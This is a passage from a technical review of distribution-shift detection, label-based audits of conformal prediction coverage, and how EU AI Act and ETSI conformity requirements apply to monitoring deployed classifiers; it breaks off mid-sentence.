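Ben-David, Lu and colleagues also examine reweighting the labelled sample to match the unlabelled inputs. They describe tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, although reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly harms it on another. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add that even under strong assumptions the number of inputs needed can grow without limit as the domain grows. Most of these inputs can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data do help a learner. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people often overinterpret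 hardness results of this kind, because the proof does not apply to problems that are efficiently learnable without shift. This dispute is about how hard it is to train a classifier, and does not affect the example of the two hospitals.

Han and colleagues prove a related result for prediction sets that must cover every label at the target rate. Returning all labels achieves this, so they ask how much larger the sets must be when the developer has no deployment labels. Suppose 20% of photographs look malignant and are malignant. Another 20% look harmless but have an unusual texture, and the rest are benign. The unusual lesions are benign at one hospital and malignant at another.

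- If the developer knows that the unusual lesions are benign, 90% coverage of each label needs an average of only 0.9 labels per photograph.
- If the developer does not know, the sets must also cover 90% of malignant lesions at the other hospital, where there are twice as many. The label "malignant" then has to appear in the sets of at least 36% of photographs instead of 18%, which raises the average to at least 1.08 labels.

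The extra labels are unnecessary at the first hospital, but the developer cannot learn this from any amount of unlabelled data. Han and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another stated link between the two distributions. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification*, likewise call reasoning about uncertainty in deployment "hopeless" without information about the type of shift. They derive guarantees for label shift.

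### How well distances have predicted accuracy

Impossibility results concern the worst case. Distances might still predict accuracy well for the shifts that developers usually meet. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tested this by treating whole datasets as data points:

1. Transform the images of a labelled dataset in many ways to produce many new datasets. The labels carry over.
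2. For each new dataset, compute the Fréchet distance to the training data and the classifier's accuracy.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from distance and other statistics of the dataset.
4. Apply the regression to a new dataset without labels.

The observed relationship was strong enough to make such predictions feasible. However, the transformations leave every label unchanged, so the constructed datasets cannot contain the concept shifts that an input distance misses.

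A later paper, *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021), predicts accuracy from a richer description of each dataset. Its root mean squared error was as low as 1.28 percentage points on artificially corrupted images, but always above 7 points on a collection of real-world images with the same labels. A 7-point error is larger than the difference between 10% and 15% miscoverage.

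*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, which introduced the difference of confidences, also compared several distances and found that neither the Fréchet distance nor MMD gave reliable estimates of accuracy under shift. The classifier's own confidence did better. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) describes Deng and Zheng's approach as the closest to its own, and reports no earlier work that provably bounds a multi-class classifier's performance from unlabelled data alone.

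On some electricity grids, a visible change in the inputs also changed what the scores meant. Operators must check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line. A full calculation for every line takes too long, so they use a fast approximate score to decide which lines to skip. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, set a threshold on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped cases would overload another line. As the load on the grid increased, the threshold still worked on one of three test networks. On the other two, the share of skipped cases that caused overloads reached 50% to 86%. On one of those two, the score predicted no overload for 97% of a group of cases that all led to one. A distance between operating conditions might have detected the higher load, but it could not have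 distinguished the network where the threshold still worked from the two where it failed.

Even a monitor with some labels can miss a small concept shift. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that route user requests and act only when confident enough. They simulated a concept shift by turning a fraction of confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Their monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. When the fraction was 2.5%, the monitor caught only 11.3% of shifts within 2,000 probes. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels by then, and the shift would add only two or three errors among them.

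Priye and colleagues compared this with a shift in the share of requests outside the classifier's scope. When that share rose to 30%, the classifier's accuracy on the requests it acted on fell to 75.3%, against a target of 90%. Reweighting with the true shares restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the classifier then acted on only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting by inputs could not correct the concept shift because the inputs had not changed. New labels restored accuracy to 91.3% when the concept shift was 5%, and the classifier then acted on 51.7% of requests. When the shift was 10%, no threshold passed the test, so the classifier acted on no requests.

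### What a random sample of labels costs

A random sample of labelled deployment inputs measures miscoverage directly, whatever the type of shift. Doctors label n photographs drawn at random from those the classifier received, and the analyst counts the k photographs whose prediction set misses the true label. The exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper-Pearson limit, is the rate u at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

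$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

If the true rate were above u, a count this low would occur less than 5% of the time. For example, with 28 misses among 281 photographs, u is 13.4%.

Priye and colleagues use the same formula to plan the sample size. The limit is at most 15% exactly when a true rate of 15% would give k or fewer misses with probability at most 5%. For 281 photographs, this holds for up to 32 misses. If the true miscoverage is 10%, the chance of 32 or fewer misses is about 81%. About 280 labels are therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence and 80% power, that miscoverage is below 15% when it is actually 10%. The hospital's bound from input distance was vacuous even with 2,000 photographs in each sample.

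The cost rises steeply as the limit approaches the true rate:

| Claim, when miscoverage is really 10% | Labels needed at 95% confidence and 80% power |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | about 80 |
| Below 15% | about 280 |
| Below 12% | about 1,550 |
| Below 11% | about 5,900 |

The audit sample has to be random. Hospitals usually biopsy only suspicious lesions, so the labels from routine care do not represent all photographs. If the prediction sets miss 5% of the diagnoses among biopsied lesions and 20% among the others, an audit of biopsied lesions will give a miss rate of about 5%, no matter how many lesions it includes.

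Repeating the audit also takes more labels. A hospital that checks every week and wants at most a 5% chance of any false pass in a year can divide the 5% among 52 checks, each of which then needs about 740 labels. Methods for continuous monitoring spread the error probability over time so that the operator can look at the results at any moment. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) cites a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks a deployed model's risk this way. The method measures losses instead of inputs, so a harmless shift does not trigger it.

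Separate guarantees for each group require even more labelled cases. To show that an error rate is below 10% when it is really 5%, Priye and colleagues need 179 cases for one group, but 450 per group for fifty groups. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. For prediction sets that cover each label separately, Han and colleagues give a formula for the minimum number of cases per label. With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite and the label enters every set. For ten diagnoses, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the minimum is 57 cases of each diagnosis. If one diagnosis makes up 1% of cases, doctors would have to label about 5,700 random photographs to find 57 cases of it.

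Average coverage can hide low coverage in a group where errors are dangerous. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a system that decides which lung cancer patients can go without human review. In their data, 22.8% of patients had the outcome that doctors wanted to predict. For these patients, average coverage of 90% guarantees coverage of only 1 − 0.1/0.228, or 56%. The audit also uses each label for only one purpose, to correct the scores, set the threshold or test the result, because using a label for several of these would make the result look better than it is.

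### Getting more from each label

A hospital can use its labels to set a new threshold instead of testing the old one. The calibration sample then comes from Q, so the ranking argument for split conformal prediction holds again under any shift. With 281 labels and alpha at 0.1, the threshold is the 254th-lowest score, and its long-run coverage is typically between 87% and 93%. Zhou and colleagues also use part of the sample to train a second model that predicts where the old classifier fails, so that prediction sets can be larger for those inputs. They use the rest to set the threshold, which guarantees average coverage even if the second model is poor.

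Prediction-powered inference uses the unlabelled inputs to make an estimate from a few labels more precise. Let m_i be 1 if the prediction set misses the true label of photograph i and 0 otherwise, and let g_i be a model's guess at the probability of a miss. With n labelled photographs and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-g_i).$$

The first term is the average guess over many photographs, and the second uses the labelled ones to correct its error. Suppose the guesses average 8.0% over the 2,000 unlabelled photographs and 8.2% over 281 labelled ones, of which 10.3% were misses. The correction is 10.3 − 8.2 = 2.1 points, so the estimate is 8.0 + 2.1 = 10.1%. If every label flipped, as at hospital B, the average guess would still be about 8%, but the correction would rise to about 82 points and the estimate to about 90%. A bad model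 therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that the model was not fitted on the same labels.

The number of labels saved depends on how well the model predicts misses. If its predictions are suitably scaled and have a correlation of 0.5 with the misses, about 218 labels give the same variance as 281 without the model. With a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 259. The exact binomial limit no longer applies because the estimate is not a simple count, so the analyst needs another confidence limit.

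Checking an update to a classifier can take few labels or none. Where the old and new versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. Balachandran uses this to approve some updates without labels and to label only disagreements for the others. In tests, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. The updates that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random. The same argument works for prediction sets. If an audit shows that the old version's miscoverage is at most 15% on current inputs, and the two versions' sets differ for at most 2% of those inputs, the new version's miscoverage is at most 17%. The audit needs labels, but unlabelled inputs are enough to bound how often the sets differ.

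Manoharan's solution for electricity grids is also a random audit. In each time window, the method runs the full calculation on a small random sample of cases and uses the exact binomial limit to choose which others to skip. It does not assume that the fast score is accurate, and if the score is poor, the operator has to run more full calculations. On all three networks, overloads among the skipped cases stayed within the limit, and the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations.

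### Back-testing a distance on earlier shifts

A developer whose classifier is already used at several hospitals may have labels from them. With these labels, the developer can check how well an input distance predicts miscoverage, using the same features and sample sizes each time. Each hospital counts as one data point, however many photographs it has.

Split conformal prediction can turn this record into a bound. Suppose the developer decides in advance to predict a miscoverage of 10% + 0.6 × W1, and has labelled data from 19 hospitals that were not used to choose this formula. For each hospital, the developer subtracts the predicted miscoverage from the true one. If a twentieth hospital is exchangeable with these 19, there is at most a 1/20 chance that its difference is the largest of the twenty, barring ties. Adding the largest of the 19 known differences to the twentieth hospital's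 predicted miscoverage therefore gives a 95% upper limit on its true miscoverage. With a W1 of 0.05 and a largest difference of 6 points, the limit is 10 + 3 + 6 = 19%.

This is far more useful than a vacuous bound, and it requires no Lipschitz constant. But the 95% is an average over hospitals of the same kind, and the new one may differ from all the others. Nineteen months at one hospital would be weaker evidence than 19 hospitals, because neighbouring months resemble each other. Miscoverage at each earlier hospital also has to be estimated, and even with 281 labels per hospital, more than 5,300 in total, the analyst must allow for sampling error.

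Artificial shifts are easier to produce, but the increase in error from 1.28 to more than 7 points shows that they can make a distance look much more reliable than it is. Back-tests also cannot cover a type of shift that has not happened yet. If the diagnoses at the earlier hospitals always followed the same rules, data from those hospitals cannot show the effect of changing them.

### When labels come late or never

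In many applications, 280 labels would be affordable, but the outcomes are not yet known. Li and colleagues predict an outcome that doctors know only after two years, so an audit with complete labels describes patients from two years earlier. A bank has the same problem with loans. It can use an input distance to compare this month's applicants with those in the last labelled group. A large distance means the old audit may no longer apply, but even when the distance is small, the audit still applies only if there has been no concept shift, which a recession could cause within weeks.

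Some labels are never observed. A bank does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a doctor who removes a lesion does not learn whether it would have spread. The bank could obtain the missing labels by granting a small random share of the loans it would normally refuse and accepting the losses, but doctors cannot leave suspicious lesions untreated for an audit. For such outcomes, the analyst has to make an assumption about the labels, and an input distance measures only how far the inputs have moved from those with observed labels.

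When labels are expensive but obtainable, distances can help the analyst choose which inputs to label. Suppose 10% of photographs lie far from all validation photographs, and the prediction sets miss 40% of the true labels there but only 6.7% elsewhere. If the analyst takes 18% of the labelled sample from the distant photographs and weights the two groups by their true shares, estimating overall miscoverage takes about 17% fewer labels than a simple random sample would need for the same precision. If the distant photographs are no harder than the rest, the estimate is still unbiased but slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample.

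## What conformity assessment asks for

A developer who must wait two years for labels may still have to show a regulator that the model works. The main European Union law on this is the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It requires accuracy and representative data from high-risk AI systems, but it sets no figure for either and does not mention transport distances. An analyst who wants to use a distance as evidence therefore has to argue separately that it is relevant to each requirement.

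### Which systems, and from when

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, so it covers the lender's credit model. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. European medical-device law requires this for most diagnostic software, so the hospital's classifier would normally be high-risk under Annex I.

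The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. An online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 15* gives the same two dates.

Systems already on the market get a grace period. If a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. A change in the inputs is not a change in the design, so a classifier sold in 2027 could be used on very different patients in 2030 and still be exempt. Medical-device law would continue to apply to it, and the Act has a separate deadline for systems that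 public authorities use.

### Duties that depend on the data

Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the product's whole life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, test the system before release and update the analysis with data from its use. It has to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance. "Miscoverage of at most 15%, with 95% confidence" would be such a threshold, but the provider has to choose and justify the numbers.

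Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the article also covers assumptions about what the data measure and represent. In the Act, "validation data" means data for tuning a model, and "testing data" means data for evaluating it independently. The labelled photographs used to set and check the hospital's thresholds serve both purposes.

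Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in both throughout its lifecycle. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose. Suppose coverage falls from 90% to 75% because hospitals have bought new cameras. The provider has changed nothing, but the system's performance is no longer consistent. The wording suggests that the provider is responsible for addressing the drop if the new cameras fall within the intended purpose.

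Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy users can expect, the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data. A sentence such as "tested only on photographs from these three cameras" would help a hospital more than a W1 of 0.05, because the hospital can check it without calculation.

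Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics and why they suit the system, dated and signed test reports, the expected accuracy and the foreseeable sources of risk. The documentation must also include the plan for monitoring the system after sale, which Article 72 requires. That article requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The Omnibus dropped a planned binding template and instead requires the European Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

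### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 determines who checks all this. For most Annex III systems, the provider alone examines its quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. A bank that develops its own credit model would follow this route, so no outsider has to see its shift estimate before the model goes into use.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception in Annex III. Their providers can assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

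Annex I systems follow the procedure in their own product law, and the Act's requirements become part of that assessment. For the hospital's classifier, a medical-device notified body would also examine accuracy, data and risk management. Such bodies can do this under their existing notification if the authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, it can do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

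### When a shift requires a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

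A shift in the inputs, however large, does not seem to be a substantial modification, because it does not change the system. The provider's response to the shift may be such a modification. If unplanned retraining on new photographs affects compliance, the classifier needs a new assessment.

The same question arises for methods that use unlabelled inputs to reset the threshold every month, such as reweighting and pseudo-calibration, because each new threshold changes which labels enter the prediction sets. A provider who wants to use such a method would be wise to describe it in the original documentation, including how far the threshold may move. The assessor could then examine the method itself, including the cases where its coverage fell far below the target.

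### No official threshold for shift

Harmonised standards could specify which metric to use. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing most of the standards for the Act. The Omnibus gives delays to these standards as one of the main reasons for the new dates. Drafts can change before publication, so a provider should not count on them to name a shift metric, a coverage guarantee or a threshold.

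The older documents do not fill this gap. BSI's *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment*, the British edition of a European technical report, covers only the assessment process and a gap analysis. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the same report, *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, lists measurement and metrics among the technical challenges.

Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists two parts of ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview from 2021, which CEN and CENELEC adopted as a technical report in 2023. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which include the verification software for Lipschitz constants. These methods could support the value of κ in a bound, but they assess the network, not the population it is used on. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, describes how to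 measure classification performance on labelled data. Technical reports and specifications do not give a presumption of conformity.

### ETSI's continuous audit

In January 2026 ETSI, the third European standards body, published a specification that does include a shift threshold, though only in an example. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026; TS 104 008) describes how to check a system repeatedly instead of once. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that one-time audits are no longer sufficient for systems whose data and models keep changing. The specification is a proposed way to meet the Act's aims, but the Act does not require it.

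The method starts with a translation from law to measurement:

1. Collect the legal and other requirements that apply to the system.
2. Choose the quality dimensions they concern, such as accuracy or robustness, and document the risks for each.
3. Turn each risk into a measurable requirement, with a metric, a unit, a threshold and a frequency.
4. Specify how software will take the measurement and how long the provider will keep the results.
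5. Run the measurements, compare them with the thresholds and update the system's conformity status.

Scheduled reviews, system updates, and events such as significant data drift each start a new assessment cycle. The provider can review the results itself or pass them to an outside assessor. A certification body can also use them to maintain a "living certificate", which it could renew or revoke as new data arrive.

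One of ETSI's two examples concerns a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. It measures drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI). The inputs are divided into bins, with a share p_i of the training data and a share q_i of the current data in bin i:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The example sets the limit at 0.20. When the index stays above the limit for three days and reaches 0.27, the system becomes temporarily "non-conformant", and the provider has eight days to retrain it on recent data. The provider can do this for sales because the true figures arrive within days. A hospital that lacks diagnoses for its recent photographs could not retrain in the same way.

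ETSI describes the PSI as an industry standard and cites a common rule that values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 show major drift. These values have no fixed relation to coverage. In the earlier toy case, the prediction sets covered only group A, and group B made up 10% of the population. If B's share rises to 25%, the PSI is 0.15 × ln 3, or about 0.16. This is below the 0.25 cutoff for major drift, although coverage has fallen from 90% to 75%. The PSI also doesn't measure how far inputs move between bins, and it compares current data with training data, which can differ from the data used to set the prediction sets' thresholds.

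ETSI's general rules are more useful to the hospital than the example. They require a provider to justify each threshold by the intended use and deployment context, and to identify known sources of uncertainty in the measurement. The hospital would therefore have to report the upper limit of 0.089 along with the measured distance of 0.05, and justify any threshold on W1 by its effect on patients.

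That explanation is hard to give, because the bound on miscoverage is vacuous at these distances. The hospital could instead set its alarm threshold to limit false alarms. If it runs the permutation test every week and raises an alarm only when the measured distance exceeds all 999 distances from shuffled data, the chance of any false alarm in a year without shift is at most 52/1,000, or about 5%.

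### Medical devices and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers of medical devices agree on updates in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each planned change, how the developer will test it and how it could affect patients. This resembles the exception for planned changes in the European Act. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request set no metric or threshold.

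The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, asks developers to define the conditions in which a system has to work, called its operational design domain, and to show that their data cover and represent that domain. The domain could include ranges of altitude, light and weather. Comparing the data with it can reveal gaps that a distance between two samples cannot. For example, if neither the validation data nor the first month of deployment contains any night flights, W1 can be zero, but the comparison with the domain would still show that nobody had tested the system at night.

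The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft. The Commission has to take them into account when it adopts rules under the separate aviation regulation.

### A failure probability fixed by an authority

Aviation guidelines also set numerical limits, allowing a critical function such as flight control to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a similar approach for AI. First, a public authority fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, which describes the variations that the system must tolerate. Then a statistical test produces an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if this bound is at most δ.

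The separation is useful because choosing δ means judging how much harm is acceptable, and developers currently make that judgement themselves. Levy and Perl want the authority to state δ publicly before the test. They argue that the resulting certificate could serve as evidence under Articles 9 and 15.

Their test, called RoMA, examines one input at a time. It makes many random variations of an image within ε and, for each variation, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong label. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate the chance that a variation causes an error. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for randomly chosen, correctly classified images of one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

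The certificate applies only if deployment inputs resemble the tested images, apart from variations within ε, and those variations occur in practice about as the test simulates them. Levy and Perl state that a material change in the deployment environment immediately invalidates the certified rate, and they rely on a separate monitor to detect inputs outside the domain. The test excludes images that the model gets wrong before any variation, so a classifier with an 8% error rate in validation could pass with a failure rate near zero.

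Another problem is that their case study of an automatic braking system uses δ = 10⁻⁹ but reports no measured failure rate. Reducing Hoeffding's margin alone to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The normal distribution cannot replace this evidence, because a few thousand variations provide almost no evidence about events that happen once in a billion. In the comparisons that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values. That is good agreement for ordinary error rates, but one percentage point is ten million times 10⁻⁹.

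An authority could adopt the first stage without RoMA. It could set a maximum miscoverage of 15% for a class of diagnostic tools, and providers could test their tools against that maximum with a few hundred randomly chosen labelled cases from the relevant hospital. W1 could then help with the monitoring that Levy and Perl leave to another system. If ε bounds how far any input may move, a lower confidence limit on W1 can show that this bound is wrong, as it can for an assumed ρ, but a small W1 can't show that the bound holds.

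### Where a distance fits, duty by duty

The roles in the table are inferences from the wording of the Act, not settled law. The last column gives the part that the text establishes.

| Provision | Possible role of the distance | What the text settles |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Shows that a foreseeable shift has occurred | The provider must analyse risks and use data from monitoring |
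| Article 10, data | Partial support for representativeness | The data must suit the intended people and setting |
| Article 13, instructions | Helps to identify conditions that users should know about | The instructions must state expected accuracy and what can affect it |
| Article 15, accuracy | No proof of accuracy without further assumptions | Performance must be appropriate and consistent |
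| Article 43, assessment | May prompt a change that needs a new assessment | A substantial modification needs one |
| Article 72, monitoring | Trigger for collecting labels | The provider must collect data on performance |
| Annex IV, documentation | One of the recorded metrics, with its limits | The provider must describe its metrics and tests |

For Article 10, a large W1 distance is good evidence that the validation inputs do not represent the hospital's patients, but a small distance is weaker evidence that they do, because a small missing group may barely change W1. Suppose 2% of the hospital's patients have a skin type that never occurs in validation, and the other 98% match the validation patients. If the feature space has diameter 1, this group can add at most 0.02 to W1, less than half of the 0.042 that the analyst would measure by chance. Article 10 refers to the groups on whom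 the system will be used, so the provider should also count how many validation cases it has from each group.

The hospital's bound is vacuous, so it is not evidence of accuracy under Article 15. Even if the bound were 15%, the provider would need other evidence for the Lipschitz constant and for unchanged label probabilities. Mukundan and colleagues make a more general point about external validity, which is whether evidence from one setting applies to another. They show that no amount of data can distinguish between explanations that predict the same observations, as with the two hospitals that have identical photographs and opposite labels. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write down each claim with its evidence, assumptions and permitted uses. The provider would then have to state that the label probabilities have not changed and explain why.

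Article 72 is the best fit, because unlabelled photographs arrive every day and calculating a distance takes little computing power. But the article requires data on performance, which the distance between two sets of inputs does not measure. A monitoring plan that contained only a distance would probably be inadequate. A stronger plan would state in advance which distance triggers a labelled sample, how many photographs the doctors will then label, and what happens to the classifier until the results arrive. It would also schedule some labelled samples even when the distance is small, to catch concept shifts.

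## Auditing a reported distance and bound

Suppose the provider of the skin classifier sends the hospital this report: "W1 between validation and deployment inputs is 0.05. The shift is small, so miscoverage stays below 15%." The provider got 15% by adding 0.05 to the 10% target rate. An auditor can check the provider's steps in order, starting with the sampling, because a badly drawn sample makes every later number unreliable.

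### Who drew the samples

The auditor needs to know who selected the 2,000 deployment photographs and from which files. If the classifier's log lists 9,000 photographs for the four weeks but the archive holds only 8,100, then 900 were removed before the sample was drawn.

If the archive is complete, the auditor can draw another 2,000 photographs at random and measure their distance from the same validation sample. McDiarmid's inequality implies that two random draws give distances more than 0.043 apart at most 5% of the time. If the provider reported 0.05 and the auditor gets 0.11, the provider's sample was almost certainly not random.

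The validation sample also needs checking for overlap with the training data. An auditor can find reused photographs by comparing the files in the two sets, and new photographs of the same patients by comparing patient numbers.

### What the provider fixed in advance

The auditor should ask for the written plan that names the features, their scale and the distance, and for proof that the plan predates the deployment sample. If there is no plan, the auditor should ask for every distance the provider computed. Splitting a total error probability of 5% across 20 candidate feature maps leaves 0.25% for each limit and raises the margin from 0.039 to 0.055. This corrects only for chance, not for shifts that a feature map hides.

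To check the scale, the auditor can recompute the distances between a few pairs of photographs. In the running example, none should exceed 1.

### Whether the figure is an upper limit

The reported 0.05 is the sample distance, not the 95% upper limit of 0.089. A provider might object that the sample distance already overestimates the true distance on average. Manole and Ramdas (2021) prove in *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* that this holds even if someone decides when to stop collecting data based on the data seen so far.

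But a distance measured from a single pair of samples can be too low. If an input equals 1 for 50% of validation cases and 60% of deployment cases, and 0 otherwise, the true W1 is 0.1. With 100 cases in each sample, the measured distance is below 0.1 about half the time.

A reported limit that is lower than the measured distance is a clear warning sign. The provider may have subtracted the permutation baseline.

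### Where the constants came from

The provider added W1 directly to the target rate, which assumes that the coverage gap is at most W1. This would be a valid bound on the gap averaged over all values of alpha if the Lipschitz constant κ and the density limit C were both 1. For the hospital's 90% sets, the bound needs a square root. Even with the provider's constants, the gap could be as large as √(2 × 0.089), or 42 percentage points, so the report should have said 52% instead of 15%.

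The auditor then asks whether the provider calculated κ from the network's weights or only searched through test photographs. A search gives only a lower limit on κ. For example, if two photographs are 0.02 apart and their scores for the same diagnosis differ by 0.06, κ is at least 3, and any lower reported value is wrong.

Validation scores can refute a value of C in the same way. If C is 1.5, at most about 30 of the 2,000 scores should fall in any interval of width 0.01. If 80 fall in the interval just below the threshold, C is too low. Passing these tests does not prove that either constant is correct.

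### What supports the label assumption

The provider should state the assumptions about labels plainly enough for a doctor to judge them, for example that the new lamp changes no diagnosis and that each diagnosis is as common as before.

The evidence must come from outside the two sets of inputs. If a new lamp caused the shift, photographs of the same lesions under both lamps would help. Pathology records can show whether the share of each diagnosis has changed, as long as doctors still choose lesions for biopsy in the same way. A provider's statement that it "has no reason to expect concept shift" is not evidence.

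### The provider's interest in the description

A provider who describes deployment too favourably can pass an audit without improving the classifier. Suppose the prediction sets miss 5% of diagnoses on photographs from the special camera and 20% on those from phones. If 80% of the hospital's photographs come from phones, miscoverage is 17%. If the provider declares that only half do, and the auditor samples accordingly, the auditor will measure about 12.5%.

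deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a penalty for such misstatements. The provider declares a share q̂_j for each context j, here each type of camera. A platform or regulator then observes the contexts that occur in use and charges λ times the average of this score, where c is the context observed:

$$S(\hat q,c)=\sum_j\left(\hat q_j-\mathbf 1\{c=j\}\right)^2.$$

The average penalty is lowest when the provider declares the true shares. A false declaration raises it by λ times the sum of the squared errors. If the true share of phones is 80% and the provider declares 50%, the increase is λ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.18λ. If λ is ten times the value to the provider of passing the audit, the increase is 1.8 times that value, so on average the provider would lose more from this false declaration than it could gain by passing.

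A provider can still gain from a small lie, because the gain grows in proportion to the error while the penalty grows with its square. The penalty therefore limits how much miscoverage a provider can hide at a net gain. In the camera example, the limit is 3.4 percentage points when λ is ten times the value of passing, and 1.1 points when it is a hundred times that value. The hospital can check the shares without diagnoses because it knows which camera took each photograph. But the penalty does not detect changes within a context, such as a different mix of diseases among phone photographs.

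deVadoss tested the penalty on 500 simulated deployments, in which a system should pass only if its failure rate was below 5%. Without a penalty, systems that should have failed passed 45.7% of the time. With λ at ten times the value of passing, they passed 0.2% of the time, about as often as with truthful declarations. All five studies in the paper are synthetic, so they show how the mechanisms work under the paper's assumptions, and we do not know how real providers would respond.

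Declared shares do not help if people treat the audited cases differently. Hospital staff might take sharper photographs on the day of an announced audit. deVadoss suggests drawing the audit from live traffic in secret:

1. Before the period starts, the auditor chooses at random which arrivals to audit, for example the 12th, the 57th and the 103rd.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to this list, a code that reveals nothing about the list but would expose any later change to it.
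3. The classifier handles all cases as usual.
4. Afterwards, the auditor reveals the list and independent experts determine the true labels.

In another simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognised every audit case and failed 60% less often on those cases. It had a 74.3% chance of passing an ordinary audit of 400 cases, but a 0.2% chance of passing a secret one. The method fails if the provider controls the labelling. deVadoss also leaves open what to do when a system changes its own inputs, as when doctors stop photographing lesions that the classifier handles badly.

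### Weekly checks

If the hospital draws 2,000 new photographs every week and computes a new 95% limit each time, each limit has up to a 5% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year could be as high as 93%. A provider who reports only the lowest limit of the year is especially likely to report one that is too low.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, as with weekly labelled audits. This raises the margin from 0.039 to 0.059, so a measured distance of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.109. The correction works even though every comparison uses the same validation sample.

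If the monitoring has no end date, the hospital can use a schedule that Balachandran proposes for an unlimited series of model updates. The schedule gives the k-th check a share of the error probability proportional to 1/k², and these shares have a finite sum. The margin is then 0.042 in the first week and 0.075 in week 52.

A different problem arises when someone adds photographs to one sample and recomputes the distance until the limit looks good enough. Manole and Ramdas give a time-uniform limit, which holds for all sample sizes at once. Let n and m be the current sample sizes, D the largest possible distance between two inputs and δ the total error probability. With one standard choice in their formula, the limit for samples of at least two is

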